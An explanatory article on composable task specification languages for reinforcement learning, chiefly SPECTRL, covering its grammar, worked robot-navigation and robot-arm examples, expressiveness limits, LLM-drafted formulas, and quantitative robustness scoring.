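# Composable Task Specification Languages for Reinforcement Learning: Reach, Avoid, Sequence and Choice

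## Why a task is hard to write as a reward

A composable task specification language is a small formal language for stating what a learning system, usually a real or simulated robot, should do. The user combines a few constructs: reach a place, avoid another, do one task after another, or do either of two tasks. Software then translates the statement into the numerical reward that reinforcement learning needs. In *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020), Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani describe one such language, SPECTRL, which they first presented in 2019 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. These languages are meant to help with tasks that have more than one part, because people find rewards for such tasks hard to write.

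### Environments, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller's surroundings, called the environment, are usually modeled as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state (or a distribution over starting states) and, for every state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. "Markov" means that this distribution is assumed to depend only on the current state and action. The learner does not know the probabilities. It can only reset the environment, try an action and observe the next state, usually in a simulator.

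A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general, the action may depend on everything that has happened so far. Jothimurugan's doctoral thesis, *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2023), calls a policy positional if the action depends only on the current state. A run, also called a rollout or trajectory, is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task. With a finite horizon, every run ends after a set number of steps.

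The designer assigns each step a number, the reward, normally through a function r(s, a) of the current state and action. A reward of this form is called Markovian. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A sparse reward is given only when the whole task is complete, so nearly all runs early in training earn zero, and a near miss gets the same reward as a run that made no progress. A shaped reward also gives partial credit for progress.

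The finite horizon matters because designers usually discount rewards when runs go on forever, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ below 1. The total then depends on when the robot finishes as well as on whether it does. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 tutorial by Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues with the same title as the thesis, gives a small example. In the starting state, one action leads straight to the goal half the time and to a dead end the other half. The other action leads to a waiting state, from which the robot reaches the goal with a small probability ε at each step, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. If the task is to reach the goal eventually, the second action is better. But with a reward of 1 for every step spent at the goal, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the tutorial's formulas give the first action an expected discounted reward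 of 4.5 and the second about 0.74. Jothimurugan proves in the thesis that, for this kind of task and any discounted reward, even one with memory, there are transition probabilities under which the policy that maximizes the reward is not the one most likely to succeed.

A finite horizon removes the difficulty. If the agent receives a reward of 1 at the end of a successful run and 0 otherwise, its expected total reward equals the probability of success. SPECTRL uses a finite horizon. However, this reward depends on the whole run and is as sparse as possible.

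### A robot, two goals and an obstacle

One task from the SPECTRL experiments shows both problems. A robot moves in a plane. Its state is its position (the experiments also track remaining fuel, which this task doesn't use). Its action is a velocity of at most 1 along each axis, and the environment adds a little random noise to it. The robot starts at (5, 0) and has 40 steps. It must reach q = (5, 10), then return to p = (5, 0), without ever entering the square O = [4, 6] × [4, 6], which lies across the straight line between p and q. The robot reaches a point when it comes within distance 1 of it along each axis.

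Suppose that a designer tries to capture this with some function r(s, a). Take a waypoint m = (3, 5), just to the left of the obstacle, and ignore the noise. The robot can travel between p and m in five steps, and between m and q in another five. Now compare two runs:

- p → m → q → m → p → m
- p → m → p → m → q → m

Each run takes 25 steps, and then the robot waits at m until time runs out. The first run completes the task. The second fails because the robot never returns to p after visiting q. Both runs contain exactly the same steps, with the same actions in the same positions, but in a different order. Any reward function r of the current state and action therefore gives the successful run and the failed run the same total.

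The robot's position doesn't show whether it has already been to q, and the right action at (5, 0) depends on this. At the start the robot has to leave for q, but when it returns it has finished the task and can take any safe action. With a third goal at (10, 0), the two visits to (5, 0) require conflicting actions, since the robot must head up the first time and right the second. As the tutorial by Jothimurugan and colleagues explains, the proper reward at a point between the two places depends on which leg of the trip the robot is on.

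A task can have a good positional policy even if no Markovian reward scores its runs correctly. In the two-goal task, the robot can go up the left side of O and come down the right side, so that no position calls for two different actions. That is probably why a competing method whose policy depends only on the state did about as well as SPECTRL on this task in at least some training runs, though it did poorly on the versions with three or more goals. A designer could reward the robot for clockwise motion around O, and the best policy might well complete the task. But such a reward describes only one solution, and a robot that circled close to the obstacle without ever coming near q could get just as much reward.

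In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered environments with finitely many states and defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of runs. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markovian reward captures. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, because no such reward makes the four constant policies better than all the others. A smaller example, with two states and two actions, shows why this can happen. Suppose the task is to use each action in exactly one state, which two policies do. If both are optimal, then both actions must be optimal in both states, so the two unacceptable policies, which use a single action throughout, are optimal too.

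Abel and colleagues also found such cases when they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no matching reward. Whether a reward exists depends on the environment as well as the task, and their algorithms can check this efficiently when the environment is finite and known. They prove their theorem with counterexamples, while *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a matching reward to exist in three classes of task.

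For the robot in the plane, adding one bit to the state, "q visited", distinguishes the two runs and makes the reward Markovian again. The reward could instead depend on arbitrary histories, but Abel and colleagues doubt that such a reward is a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length.

### What the designer has to settle by hand

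Adding the bit is easier than designing the rewards. Suppose the designer leaves out the bit and gives a reward of 1 for each step near q and 1 for each step near p. The robot then does best by staying at p, where it starts and earns a reward at all 40 steps, because making the trip would earn it nothing for most of the twenty steps it spends travelling. So the designer must reward each subgoal only once, and p only after q, which takes a flag for each. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) repeats a well-known example of the same fault, in which a cleaning robot rewarded for each mess it clears up may learn to make messes first.

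The penalty for a collision is also hard to set. Li and colleagues wrote two rewards by hand, to compare with their own method, for a simulated arm that had to reach a goal while avoiding two obstacles. The first gives +5 near the goal, −2 inside an obstacle and 0 elsewhere. If the arm collects these at every step, a shortcut that spends one step inside an obstacle and reaches the goal one step sooner gains 5 − 2 = 3, so the reward favours the collision. The second is −c₁ times the distance to the goal plus c₂ times the summed distances to the obstacles. Far from the goal and obstacles, the three distances are nearly equal, so if c₂ exceeds half of c₁, the reward keeps growing as the arm moves away from all of them. Raising the collision penalty does not solve the problem by itself. Early in training, a policy that sets out for q will often enter O, and if the penalty is large enough, the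 learner may settle on never leaving p.

Partial credit also causes problems. Suppose the reward at each step is minus the robot's distance to its current target. The straight line to q runs through O, so a robot at (5, 3.9) must first move away from q to get around O. A sidestep to (3.9, 3.9) increases its distance from 6.1 to 6.2. A worse problem arises when the robot reaches q, because the target switches to p, ten units away, and the reward drops from about −1 to −10. The whole trip back gives a total reward of about −55, while hovering just short of q for the remaining 31 steps gives about −31. The learner therefore does better by never reaching q, unless the designer adds a bonus for reaching it, which must then be weighed against the collision penalty again.

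An experienced designer would find a remedy for each of these faults, but the remedies interact, and the designer has to work them out again for every task. Jothimurugan and colleagues also cite subgoals that the robot can meet in more than one way as a difficulty, and note that rewards become harder to write as tasks become longer and more deeply nested. Two rewards that encode the same task can differ greatly in how quickly a learner makes progress with them.

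None of these decisions comes from what the user wants, which is for the robot to go to q, come back and keep out of O. In their tutorial, Jothimurugan and colleagues attribute the problem to reward engineering itself, which mixes specifying the task with shaping a reward that leads the learner to do it. Abel and colleagues similarly distinguish using reward to define a task from using it to lay a trail of "bread crumbs" towards it, and they limit their theorems to the first. Because a single function r(s, a) has to do both jobs, a change that helps learning can also change the task without anyone noticing.

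### Stating the task in logic

Temporal logic, which computer scientists have used since the 1970s to reason about sequences of events, can do the first job without the second. Its two basic operators apply to a whole run. "Eventually b" is true if b holds in at least one state of the run, and "always b" is true if b holds in every state. The robot's task becomes "eventually near q and, after that, eventually near p" together with "always outside O". This formula contains no weights, and it is true of the first run above and false of the second.

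A learner still needs a reward, which SPECTRL's compiler derives from a formula. The user writes the formula using predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on single states, and gives each predicate a score that is positive exactly when the test holds and grows with the margin. The compiler turns the formula into a monitor, a small finite-state machine that tracks which subtasks the robot has completed, so the user doesn't have to design flags for this by hand. It then combines the monitor and the scores into a shaped reward that gives credit for each finished subtask and for closeness to the next. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on that reward, and the policy receives both the monitor's state and the robot's state as input.

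Before SPECTRL, Li and colleagues had already derived rewards from temporal logic. They defined truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL), a logic for finite runs whose operators include "eventually", "always", "until" and "then". It assigns every run a score, called the robustness degree, which they used directly as the reward. They reported faster learning in simulation than with their hand-written rewards, and they trained a real two-armed robot to place toast. Their reward respects order because it is computed from the entire run. But their method has no counterpart to SPECTRL's monitor, so a policy that sees only the current position cannot tell a first visit to (5, 0) from a second. Reward machines, from another line of work, provide this memory, but the user has to hand-design the finite-state machine and the reward function attached to each of its states.

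SPECTRL combined the two approaches. Jothimurugan and colleagues generate the machine from the formula and shape the reward automatically along the machine's structure. Unlike a reward machine, their machine has registers, which are memory cells that hold real-valued scores. Their language is narrower than full temporal logic because the automatic shaping depends on that restriction.

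## Writing a task with achieve, ensuring, sequence and choice

In SPECTRL, a predicate tests a single state, and a specification, built from predicates, is true or false of a whole run. Users can put almost any test into a predicate but can combine specifications in only a few ways. Most tasks that are awkward to write in SPECTRL are awkward because of this limit.

### The grammar and its meaning

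The user first defines atomic predicates. For the robot in the plane, Jothimurugan and colleagues use "reach x", with the same distance of 1 as before, and "avoid O", which holds outside O. Larger predicates join these with "and" (∧) or "or" (∨). With p for an atomic predicate and b for any predicate, the grammar is:

```
b ::= p | (b₁ ∧ b₂) | (b₁ ∨ b₂)
```

A specification φ takes one of four forms:

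```
φ ::= achieve b | φ₁ ensuring b | φ₁; φ₂ | φ₁ or φ₂
```

- A run satisfies "achieve b" if b holds in at least one of its states.
- It satisfies "φ ensuring b" if it satisfies φ and b holds in every state.
- It satisfies "φ₁; φ₂" if there is a point at which one can cut it so that the part before the cut satisfies φ₁ and the part after it satisfies φ₂.
- It satisfies "φ₁ or φ₂" if it satisfies at least one of the two.

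Specifications can nest to any depth, but only a predicate may follow "achieve" or "ensuring". A run satisfies a sequence if it can be split at some point, which the user does not specify, so that the first part satisfies the first specification and the second part satisfies the second. Each part needs at least one state, and no state counts for both parts. For "achieve b; achieve b′", the robot therefore has to satisfy b and then b′ at two different moments, even if their regions overlap.

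The published definitions differ on whether the last state of a run counts. A run of t steps has t + 1 states, s₀ to s_t. The 2019 definition tests only the states before s_t, while the definition in the appendix to Jothimurugan and colleagues' 2025 tutorial also tests s_t. With 40 steps, a robot that first gets back to p at step 40 fails under the 2019 definition and succeeds under the 2025 one. For a robot that finishes early and strays into O at step 40, the results are reversed. The definitions also write the cut between the two parts of a sequence differently, but they agree apart from the final state. In the 2019 definition, the two parts share the state at the cut, but it counts only for the later part because the definition skips the last state of every part.

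### Three tasks written out

The task of going to q = (5, 10) and back to p = (5, 0) without entering O becomes:

```
(achieve reach q; achieve reach p) ensuring avoid O
```

Jothimurugan and colleagues shorten the part in parentheses to "achieve (reach q; reach p)". Their full example also keeps the fuel positive, which only requires extending the predicate after "ensuring" to "avoid O ∧ fuel > 0". In the first of the two runs compared earlier, p → m → q → m → p → m, the robot is near q at step 10 and near p again at step 20, so any cut between those steps puts q before p. In the other run, p → m → p → m → q → m, the robot is near p at steps 0 and 10 and near q only at step 20, so no cut puts q before p.

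A second task gives the robot a choice of (5, 10) or (10, 0) on the way to (10, 10):

```
((achieve reach (5,10) or achieve reach (10,0)); achieve reach (10,10)) ensuring avoid O
```

The inner parentheses matter because if "or" applied last, a robot that went to (5, 10) and stopped there would have finished. *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications* (Subramanian, Roy and Bansal, 2026) uses a formula of the same shape for a family of navigation tasks whose start and final goal shift from one task to the next. Its grammar has the same four constructs as the first paper, published seven years earlier.

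The third task is for a simulated robot arm that has to pick up a block from a random place on a table and bring it to a goal g. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, describe the arm's state with 25 numbers, including the position of the gripper, the position of the block relative to it, and the distance between the gripper's fingers. They define four atomic predicates:

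- NearObj holds when the gripper is slightly above the block and open to about twice the block's width.
- HoldingObj holds when the gripper is at the block and the distance between its fingers is close to the block's width.
- LiftedObj holds when the block's height exceeds a threshold just above the table.
- ObjAt[g] holds when the block is close to g.

Each "close" is a squared distance below some constant. The specification, with "achieve" left out before each predicate, is:

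```
NearObj; HoldingObj; LiftedObj; ObjAt[g]
```

A harder version ends with a choice between two pairs of goals, (ObjAt[g₁]; ObjAt[g₂]) or (ObjAt[g₃]; ObjAt[g₄]).

### How far "ensuring" reaches

A constraint applies only to the specification that "ensuring" follows. Let A be "achieve reach q", B "achieve reach p" and b "avoid O", and suppose the robot goes around O on the way up to q, then comes straight down through O to p. This run satisfies (A ensuring b); B, because the run can be split right after the robot reaches q, and b has to hold only before the split. It does not satisfy (A; B) ensuring b, which requires the robot to avoid O for the whole run. The narrower form is useful when a constraint applies to only one leg of the task, such as "carry no more than one box until you reach the depot".

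A; (B ensuring b) applies the constraint b only after the cut, which can come later than the visit to q, so it is weaker than a constraint on the whole return leg. The same robot satisfies it by reaching q at step 10, crossing O at steps 14 to 16 and reaching p at step 20. If the cut comes after step 16, the earlier part contains a visit to q, and the later part stays outside O and ends at p. The same is true of the abstract graph that Jothimurugan and colleagues constructed in 2021, in which each edge is a separate subtask. On the edge from q to p, they count as safe any stretch of states followed by a stretch outside O.

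To constrain the return leg properly, the author has to put the visit to q inside the constraint. Let "true" be an atomic predicate that holds everywhere. Then

```
achieve true; ((achieve reach q; achieve reach p) ensuring avoid O)
```

leaves the trip up free but requires some unbroken stretch from q to p that stays outside O.

Whether a collision after the robot finishes counts as a failure also depends on the definition. On a 40-step run, (A; B) ensuring b requires b to hold throughout the run, so a robot that returns to p at step 20 and enters O at step 30 fails. For runs that never end, the 2021 paper and the tutorial define a run as successful if some initial part of it satisfies the formula. The first 20 steps do, so the later collision doesn't matter.

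### Formulas that are too weak

One state is enough for "achieve". Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest that a user might want a quadcopter to fly to q, take a photograph there and return to its owner at p. In the successful run above the robot is near q at step 10 only, so it would satisfy the formula by flying past. If the camera needs three steps, the author can write:

```
(achieve reach q; ((achieve true; achieve true; achieve true) ensuring reach q);
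 achieve reach p) ensuring avoid O
```

Each "achieve true" takes at least one state, so the middle part covers at least three states, and "ensuring reach q" requires the robot to be near q in all of them. If the state included the robot's speed, "achieve (reach q ∧ slow)" would be a shorter way to prevent flybys, but in this environment velocity is the action and the predicates depend only on position and fuel.

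The robot-arm formula has a similar gap. It requires the gripper to hold the block in some state before the block is in the air, and then nothing more about the grip. An arm that lifts the block, drops it and pushes it along the table to g satisfies the formula if g is on the table. So does an arm that throws the block past a goal in the air, as long as the block is close to g in one state. The learning curves for this task would not reveal such behavior, because they plot an estimate of the satisfaction probability, which counts these runs as successes. A better formula is:

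```
NearObj; HoldingObj; ((LiftedObj; ObjAt[g]) ensuring HoldingObj)
```

The run must now contain an unbroken stretch that starts with the block off the table, ends with it at g, and has it in the gripper throughout. On a finite run, the constraint then lasts until the end, so an author who wants the arm to let go should add a last step such as "achieve (ObjAt[g] ∧ Open)", where Open tests for a wide gripper. This version still allows the arm to push the block most of the way and lift it just before the goal. HoldingObj checks only distances, so a gripper that surrounds the block without touching it may also pass.

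The robot can also pass through an obstacle undetected, because the predicates test only the state at each step and not the path between states. For example, a robot at (3.9, 4.6) can move to (4.6, 3.9) in one step. Both points lie outside O = [4, 6] × [4, 6], but the straight line between them crosses a corner of O. Since the robot moves at most 1 unit along each axis per step, ignoring noise, enlarging O by half a unit on every side in the predicate prevents this.

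Someone writing a formula can find many of these faults before training. Whether a run satisfies a formula depends only on the run's list of states, so the writer can write down a few bad runs, such as one that drops the block, and check that they don't satisfy the formula. Automatic tightening helps less with these faults. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar et al., 2026) refines SPECTRL formulas so that every run that satisfies the new formula also satisfies the old one, but its tool responds to failures in learning, and a learner may have no trouble with a formula that is too weak.

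### What the grammar leaves out

SPECTRL has no "and" between specifications. The predicate-level "and" does not replace it: "achieve (reach (5,10) ∧ reach (10,0))" asks for a single state near both points, which is impossible. To ask for visits to both in any order, the author has to list the orders:

```
(achieve reach (5,10); achieve reach (10,0)) or (achieve reach (10,0); achieve reach (5,10))
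```

A run can visit three places in 6 different orders and five places in 120. Written out in full, the formula for five places contains 600 "achieve" clauses, and merging the common beginnings of these orders reduces this only to 325. If some of the places overlap, the formula also needs alternatives for runs that visit two of them in the same state.

Several papers describe the language differently. In the related-work section of their 2021 paper, Jothimurugan and colleagues credit SPECTRL with "sequences, disjunctions, and conjunctions of subtasks", but the grammar in the same paper has no conjunction of specifications. Descriptions of the predicates also vary. The 2019 grammar combines them with "and" and "or" but has no "not". *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) allows any Boolean combination of atomic predicates, which would include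 negation, while *Generalization of Compositional Tasks with Logical Specification via Implicit Planning* (2024) allows only "and". The differences over predicates are harmless because an atomic predicate can be any function of the state, so the user can define a missing one, just as "avoid O" is the negation of "inside O". The error about conjunctions of subtasks matters more, because a reader who relies on it will expect to write the any-order task in one line.

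SPECTRL cannot negate a whole specification, so the author has to find a positive equivalent. Suppose the robot must never visit q after p. The author cannot write "not (achieve reach p; achieve reach q)". A run meets the requirement if the robot avoids p throughout, avoids q throughout, or avoids p up to some cut and q after it. SPECTRL can express all three alternatives with "ensuring".

In 2021, Jothimurugan and colleagues listed two more features as future additions: conditionals, where the robot does a subtask only if it observes something, and iteration, where it repeats a subtask until some objective is met. "Or" can't replace a conditional because it lets the robot choose which branch to follow. If a delivery robot must recharge when its battery runs low, the user can write one branch in which the battery never runs low and another in which the robot visits the charger after it does.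 Each additional independent condition multiplies the number of branches. A loop such as "fetch boxes until the shelf is empty" has to be written as a choice among one round, two rounds, and so on up to some maximum.

SPECTRL has no general way to express deadlines, because repeating a state in a run that satisfies a formula gives a longer run that satisfies it too. "Achieve" still has its state, "ensuring" has no new state to fail on, and in a sequence the extra state joins whichever part it falls in. So unless all runs have the same length, no formula can distinguish a robot that reaches q at step 10 from one that waits a step first and arrives at step 11. If every run has 40 steps, the 2019 definition tests 40 states, so "achieve reach q" followed by 29 copies of "achieve true" holds only if the robot gets near q by step 10. It is easier to add a clock to the state and write "achieve (reach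 q ∧ time ≤ 10)".

The fixed run length also explains why these gaps are compatible with a very general theorem. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* contains a proof that every finitary specification, meaning one whose truth depends only on the first H steps, has an equivalent SPECTRL formula. The construction lists the acceptable runs and writes each as a sequence of H predicates, one per step. This works on runs with exactly H tested states, because each predicate has to take exactly one state. But the theorem covers infinite runs, where it cannot hold under the tutorial's rule that some initial part of the run must satisfy the formula, since "reach q by step H" is finitary and repeating a state can make it false. The construction is also impractical. With two atomic predicates, each state has four possible combinations of truth values, so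 there are 4⁴⁰, or about 10²⁴, patterns over 40 steps.

The language cannot express endless tasks, such as repeatedly monitoring an area, because no finite part of a run can show that the robot will keep coming back. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* leaves the extension of its method to infinite-horizon specifications for future work. The tutorial reviews proofs that, without extra assumptions about the environment, no learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for general infinite-horizon specifications after a number of samples fixed in advance. Such algorithms do exist for finitary specifications, which is a reason to stay with finite tasks.

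### Other ways to write the same tasks

TLTL, which Li and colleagues introduced, has "and", "not", "until" and "next" operators that apply to whole formulas, so its users can write the any-order task as a conjunction. LTLf, which is linear temporal logic (LTL) applied to finite runs, has the same connectives and can express anything that a SPECTRL formula can, since it can describe cuts as well as single events. A hand-drawn reward machine can contain loops through several states, while the monitor that SPECTRL's compiler builds can only loop from a state back to itself.

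| Task | SPECTRL | TLTL and LTLf | Reward machine by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| q, then p, never in O | one line | one line | a few states |
| Five places in any order | 120 orderings | five clauses with "and" | 32 states, one for each set of places visited |
| Never q after p | three alternatives | one line | one extra state to remember p |
| q by step 10 | a clock in the state, or padding at a fixed length | nested "next" | about ten counting states |
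| Repeat a round until some condition holds | a choice among fixed numbers of rounds | often possible, depending on the round | a loop |
| Patrol forever | no | no, but LTL on infinite runs can | a loop |

Current benchmarks include tasks that use connectives SPECTRL lacks. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) tests learning methods on LTL formulas for navigation and for a robot arm among colored regions. One of its finite tasks joins two ordered chains of visits with "and", and each chain has its own regions to avoid between visits. Someone writing this task in SPECTRL would have to list the ways the two chains can interleave and split each constraint at the other chain's visits. Another task, to visit blue and green again and again while never touching yellow or magenta, cannot be written in SPECTRL.

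The comparison so far covers only which runs count as successes, not the partial credit that SPECTRL's compiler supplies. Jothimurugan and colleagues note that reward machines generated from temporal logic give sparse rewards. SPECTRL's small grammar restricts the user very little on tasks with a few ordered steps and some safe regions, which make up nearly all of the SPECTRL experiments. For a task with many unordered parts, LTLf or a hand-drawn reward machine is the better notation.

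### Formulas drafted by language models

Users who don't want to write logic can ask a language model to do it. Most recent work targets LTL or reward machines rather than SPECTRL. *LTLCodeGen* (2025) translates instructions for a mobile robot into syntactically correct LTL formulas and plans a path from them. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) restricts the model's output to the logic's grammar, and *RM-VLM* (2026) converts a task description into a reward machine tied to images.

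According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), leading models produce well-formed LTL more than 90% of the time, but the formulas often fail to capture the intended property. The survey's exact figures for correctness are for a related task, translating descriptions into PDDL, a language for planning problems. On the Planetarium benchmark, GPT-4o, given no examples, wrote valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases and correct PDDL in only 24.8%. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. These figures are only a rough guide to temporal logic, because a PDDL problem lists objects, starting facts and goals rather than an order of events. Newer models may well do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

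*Can LLMs Translate Human Instructions into a Reinforcement Learning Agent's Internal Emergent Symbolic Representation?* (2025) also tested whether language models could map instructions onto symbols that a reinforcement learning agent had formed for itself while learning to move a simulated ant through a maze and past a block. All the models scored above 0.5 on the measure used, and GPT o3-mini scored highest. The models had more trouble when the ant had to use the block as a tool.

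SPECTRL's grammar is small enough that a model should rarely make syntax errors in it, but the weak formulas above have no syntax errors either. A planner or learner that satisfies a drafted formula gives the user only what the draft requires. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes LIMP, a system that translates instructions into temporal logic and synthesizes robot behavior from the result. The paper claims that this behavior is correct only relative to the translated specification, the places and objects the system matched to its words, and the modeled actions. Someone still has to check whether the translation and the matching express the task the user had in mind.

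## Scoring how well a run meets the task

A reward that depends only on whether a run satisfies its specification is sparse. Quantitative semantics replaces true and false with a real-valued score that is positive exactly when the run satisfies the specification. The size of a negative score shows roughly how far the run fell short. SPECTRL takes this idea from temporal logic, where researchers call the score robustness.

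### From predicates to runs

For each atomic predicate, the user supplies a function that gives every state such a score, which should be larger where the predicate holds by a wider margin. Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest these two:

```
reach x:  1 − d(s, x)
avoid O:  d(s, O)
```

Here d is the largest-coordinate distance, which is the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps. The distance to O is the distance to its nearest point, so it is 0 inside O. The minimum of two scores stands for "and" because it is positive only if both scores are, and the maximum stands for "or".

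The same two operations turn the scores of states into the score of a run. For a run with states s₀ to s_t:

```
achieve b:     max over i < t of b(sᵢ)
φ ensuring b:  min of φ(run), b(s₀), …, b(s_{t−1})
φ₁; φ₂:        max over i < t of min( φ₁(s₀ … sᵢ), φ₂(sᵢ … s_t) )
φ₁ or φ₂:      max( φ₁(run), φ₂(run) )
```

"Achieve" takes the score of the best state, and "ensuring" caps the score at that of the worst state. A sequence is scored by splitting the run at every possible point, taking the lower of the two parts' scores at each split, and keeping the highest result. Jothimurugan's thesis gives the same formulas but shifts the indices so that the last state also counts.

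A maximum is positive exactly when at least one of its terms is positive, and a minimum is positive exactly when all of its terms are. The formulas therefore match the definitions of the four constructs, so a run's score is positive exactly when the run satisfies the specification.

### A run scored by hand

This example reuses the specification "(achieve reach q; achieve reach p) ensuring avoid O", with q = (5, 10), p = (5, 0) and O = [4, 6] × [4, 6]. To keep the arithmetic short, the robot moves much farther per step than the real environment allows. Its six states are (5, 0), (7.5, 5), (5, 9.6), (7, 5), (5, 0.3) and (5, 0.3). The last state appears twice so that the published definitions, which treat the final state differently, give the same result.

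| State | reach q | reach p | avoid O |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | −9 | 1 | 4 |
| (7.5, 5) | −4 | −4 | 1.5 |
| (5, 9.6) | 0.6 | −8.6 | 3.6 |
| (7, 5) | −4 | −4 | 1 |
| (5, 0.3) | −8.7 | 0.7 | 3.7 |

If the cut comes before the visit to (5, 9.6), the first part scores −4 at best. If it comes just after, the first part scores 0.6 and the second 0.7. The second part doesn't get the perfect score for p because that occurs at the start of the run, which is in the first part. The sequence scores the lower of the two, 0.6. The closest approach to O scores 1, so the whole run scores the minimum of 0.6 and 1, which is 0.6.

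If we replace (7, 5) with (5, 5), the center of the obstacle, the scores for q and p stay the same, but the worst "avoid" score drops to 0, and so does the score of the run. The run fails because its score is not positive.

The 0.6 is also a safety margin: any run whose states each differ from the corresponding state here by less than 0.6 along each axis also completes the task. Every score in the table is a distance, or 1 minus a distance, so moving a state by that much changes its scores by less than 0.6, and taking minimums and maximums cannot enlarge the change.

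SPECTRL's compiler keeps the minimums and maximums of the run-level formulas but applies them to one choice of moments at which the subtasks count as done, and it stores the scores in the monitor's registers. It does not use the formulas directly as its reward because they score a run by its best cut, which can be found only once the whole run is known, while the policy's actions during the run must depend on whether it is heading for q or for p.

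### Where the scores mislead

The sign of the score is reliable, but a learner also uses its size, which depends on choices unrelated to the task.

One such choice is the unit of measurement. Jothimurugan and colleagues score "fuel > 0" by the fuel remaining, which starts at 7. Suppose the run above ends with 2 units left. The minimum of 0.6 and 2 is 0.6, so fuel doesn't affect the score. If the user instead measures fuel as a fraction of the starting amount, the same 2 units become 2/7, and the run's score drops to about 0.29. A learner could then improve this run's score only by saving fuel, although neither the run nor the task has changed.

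Li and colleagues had this problem with their toast-placing robot. Its gripper opening ranged from 0 to 100, while the other predicates tested positions, so they rescaled the gripper scores by hand. They warned that a learner may otherwise focus entirely on one subtask. *PlatoLTL* (2026), a method for training on many temporal logic tasks, automates the rescaling. It maps each score into a bounded range, sets the scale from the sizes of the scores seen early in training, and adjusts it later within fixed limits. The designer still faces a trade-off, because a small scale gives sharp guidance near a predicate's boundary and almost none far from it, while a large scale spreads the guidance out.

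The "avoid" score is 0 everywhere in O, so a robot that clips a corner scores the same as one that drives through the center. The score also has no effect until the robot has completed all its subtasks, because it is never negative and until then a negative reach score determines the minimum. For example, a robot that drives straight through O to q and back scores 0, while one that goes around O both ways but turns back 1.5 units from q scores −0.5, so the run with the collision ranks higher.

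The user can repair part of this by giving states inside O a negative score that falls with depth. The score at the center of O would be −1, so the near miss would rank above the collision. Li and colleagues scored obstacles this way. They found that letting the simulated arm pass through obstacles during training helped learning more than ending the attempt at first contact. But a careful robot that turns back 3 units from q scores −2, still below the one that drives through O.

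Whether 0 counts as success also matters for the signed score. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, count it as success, as some of the literature does. Under that convention, the flat "avoid" score would count every collision as a success.

The minimum depends only on its worst term. Li and colleagues see this as an advantage because it focuses the learner on the bottleneck, but Varnai and Dimarogonas call it the shadowing problem. If several terms are equally bad, improving one of them does not change the minimum, so a learner that explores by small random changes gets no signal of progress.

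For a sequence, the consequences are worse. Take the waypoint m = (3, 5) again, five steps from both p and q at the robot's normal speed:

- A robot that goes from p to m and waits there scores −4.
- A robot that goes from p through m to q, comes back to m and waits there also scores −4.
- A robot that goes from p through m to q and waits there scores −5.

The second robot finishes the first subtask and half of the second but gets no credit for this progress. The third scores lower than the robot that never reached q. After reaching q, the third robot stays at least 10 units from p, so the best cut is halfway up, where the first part of the run ends 5 units from q and the second begins 6 units from p.

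A maximum has a similar fault. In the task that offers a choice of (5, 10) or (10, 0), the robot starts 10 units from (5, 10) and 5 units from (10, 0). The choice scores −4, from the nearer goal, and a few steps towards (5, 10) do not change that score, even if (10, 0) cannot be reached.

Straight-line distance also doesn't account for walls, as a reviewer of the SPECTRL paper by Jothimurugan and colleagues pointed out. Suppose the goal is 3 units away on the other side of a wall and the nearest door is 8 units away. A robot pressed against the wall scores −2. Since "achieve" keeps the best state of the run, the score stays at −2 as the robot walks to the door and rises only once the robot is within 3 units of the goal on the far side. The learner has to find the whole detour by luck. The reviewer later accepted that the experiments already included an obstacle, but those experiments don't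 test this case because the robot can enter the obstacle region O. The user could replace the straight-line distance with the length of the shortest open path, which keeps the sign correct but requires a map.

### Smoother versions of minimum and maximum

Most work on alternatives to the minimum and maximum concerns signal temporal logic (STL), a logic for real-valued signals that uses the same scores and puts time limits on its operators. Much of this work is for planners that have a model of the robot and improve a run by following the gradient of its score. The gradient of the exact score can jump where a different term becomes the minimum or maximum. Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, explain that exact solvers need a new integer variable for each predicate at each time step, and that the computation grows exponentially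 with the number of these variables.

The usual smooth replacement is the log-sum-exp:

```
max(a₁, …, a_m) ≈  (1/k) ln( e^(k·a₁) + … + e^(k·a_m) )
min(a₁, …, a_m) ≈ −(1/k) ln( e^(−k·a₁) + … + e^(−k·a_m) )
```

The smooth maximum is too high, and the smooth minimum too low, by at most ln(m)/k, so a larger k gives a closer approximation. *ScanSTL* (2026), a tool for computing STL scores in parallel, provides this version separately from its exact evaluator and warns that extreme scores or values of k can cause numerical errors. The log-sum-exp weakens shadowing as well as removing the kinks. With k = 10, the smooth minimum of 0.6 and 0.7 is 0.57. If the robot returns exactly to p, so that 0.7 becomes 1, the smooth minimum rises to 0.60, while the exact minimum stays at 0.6.

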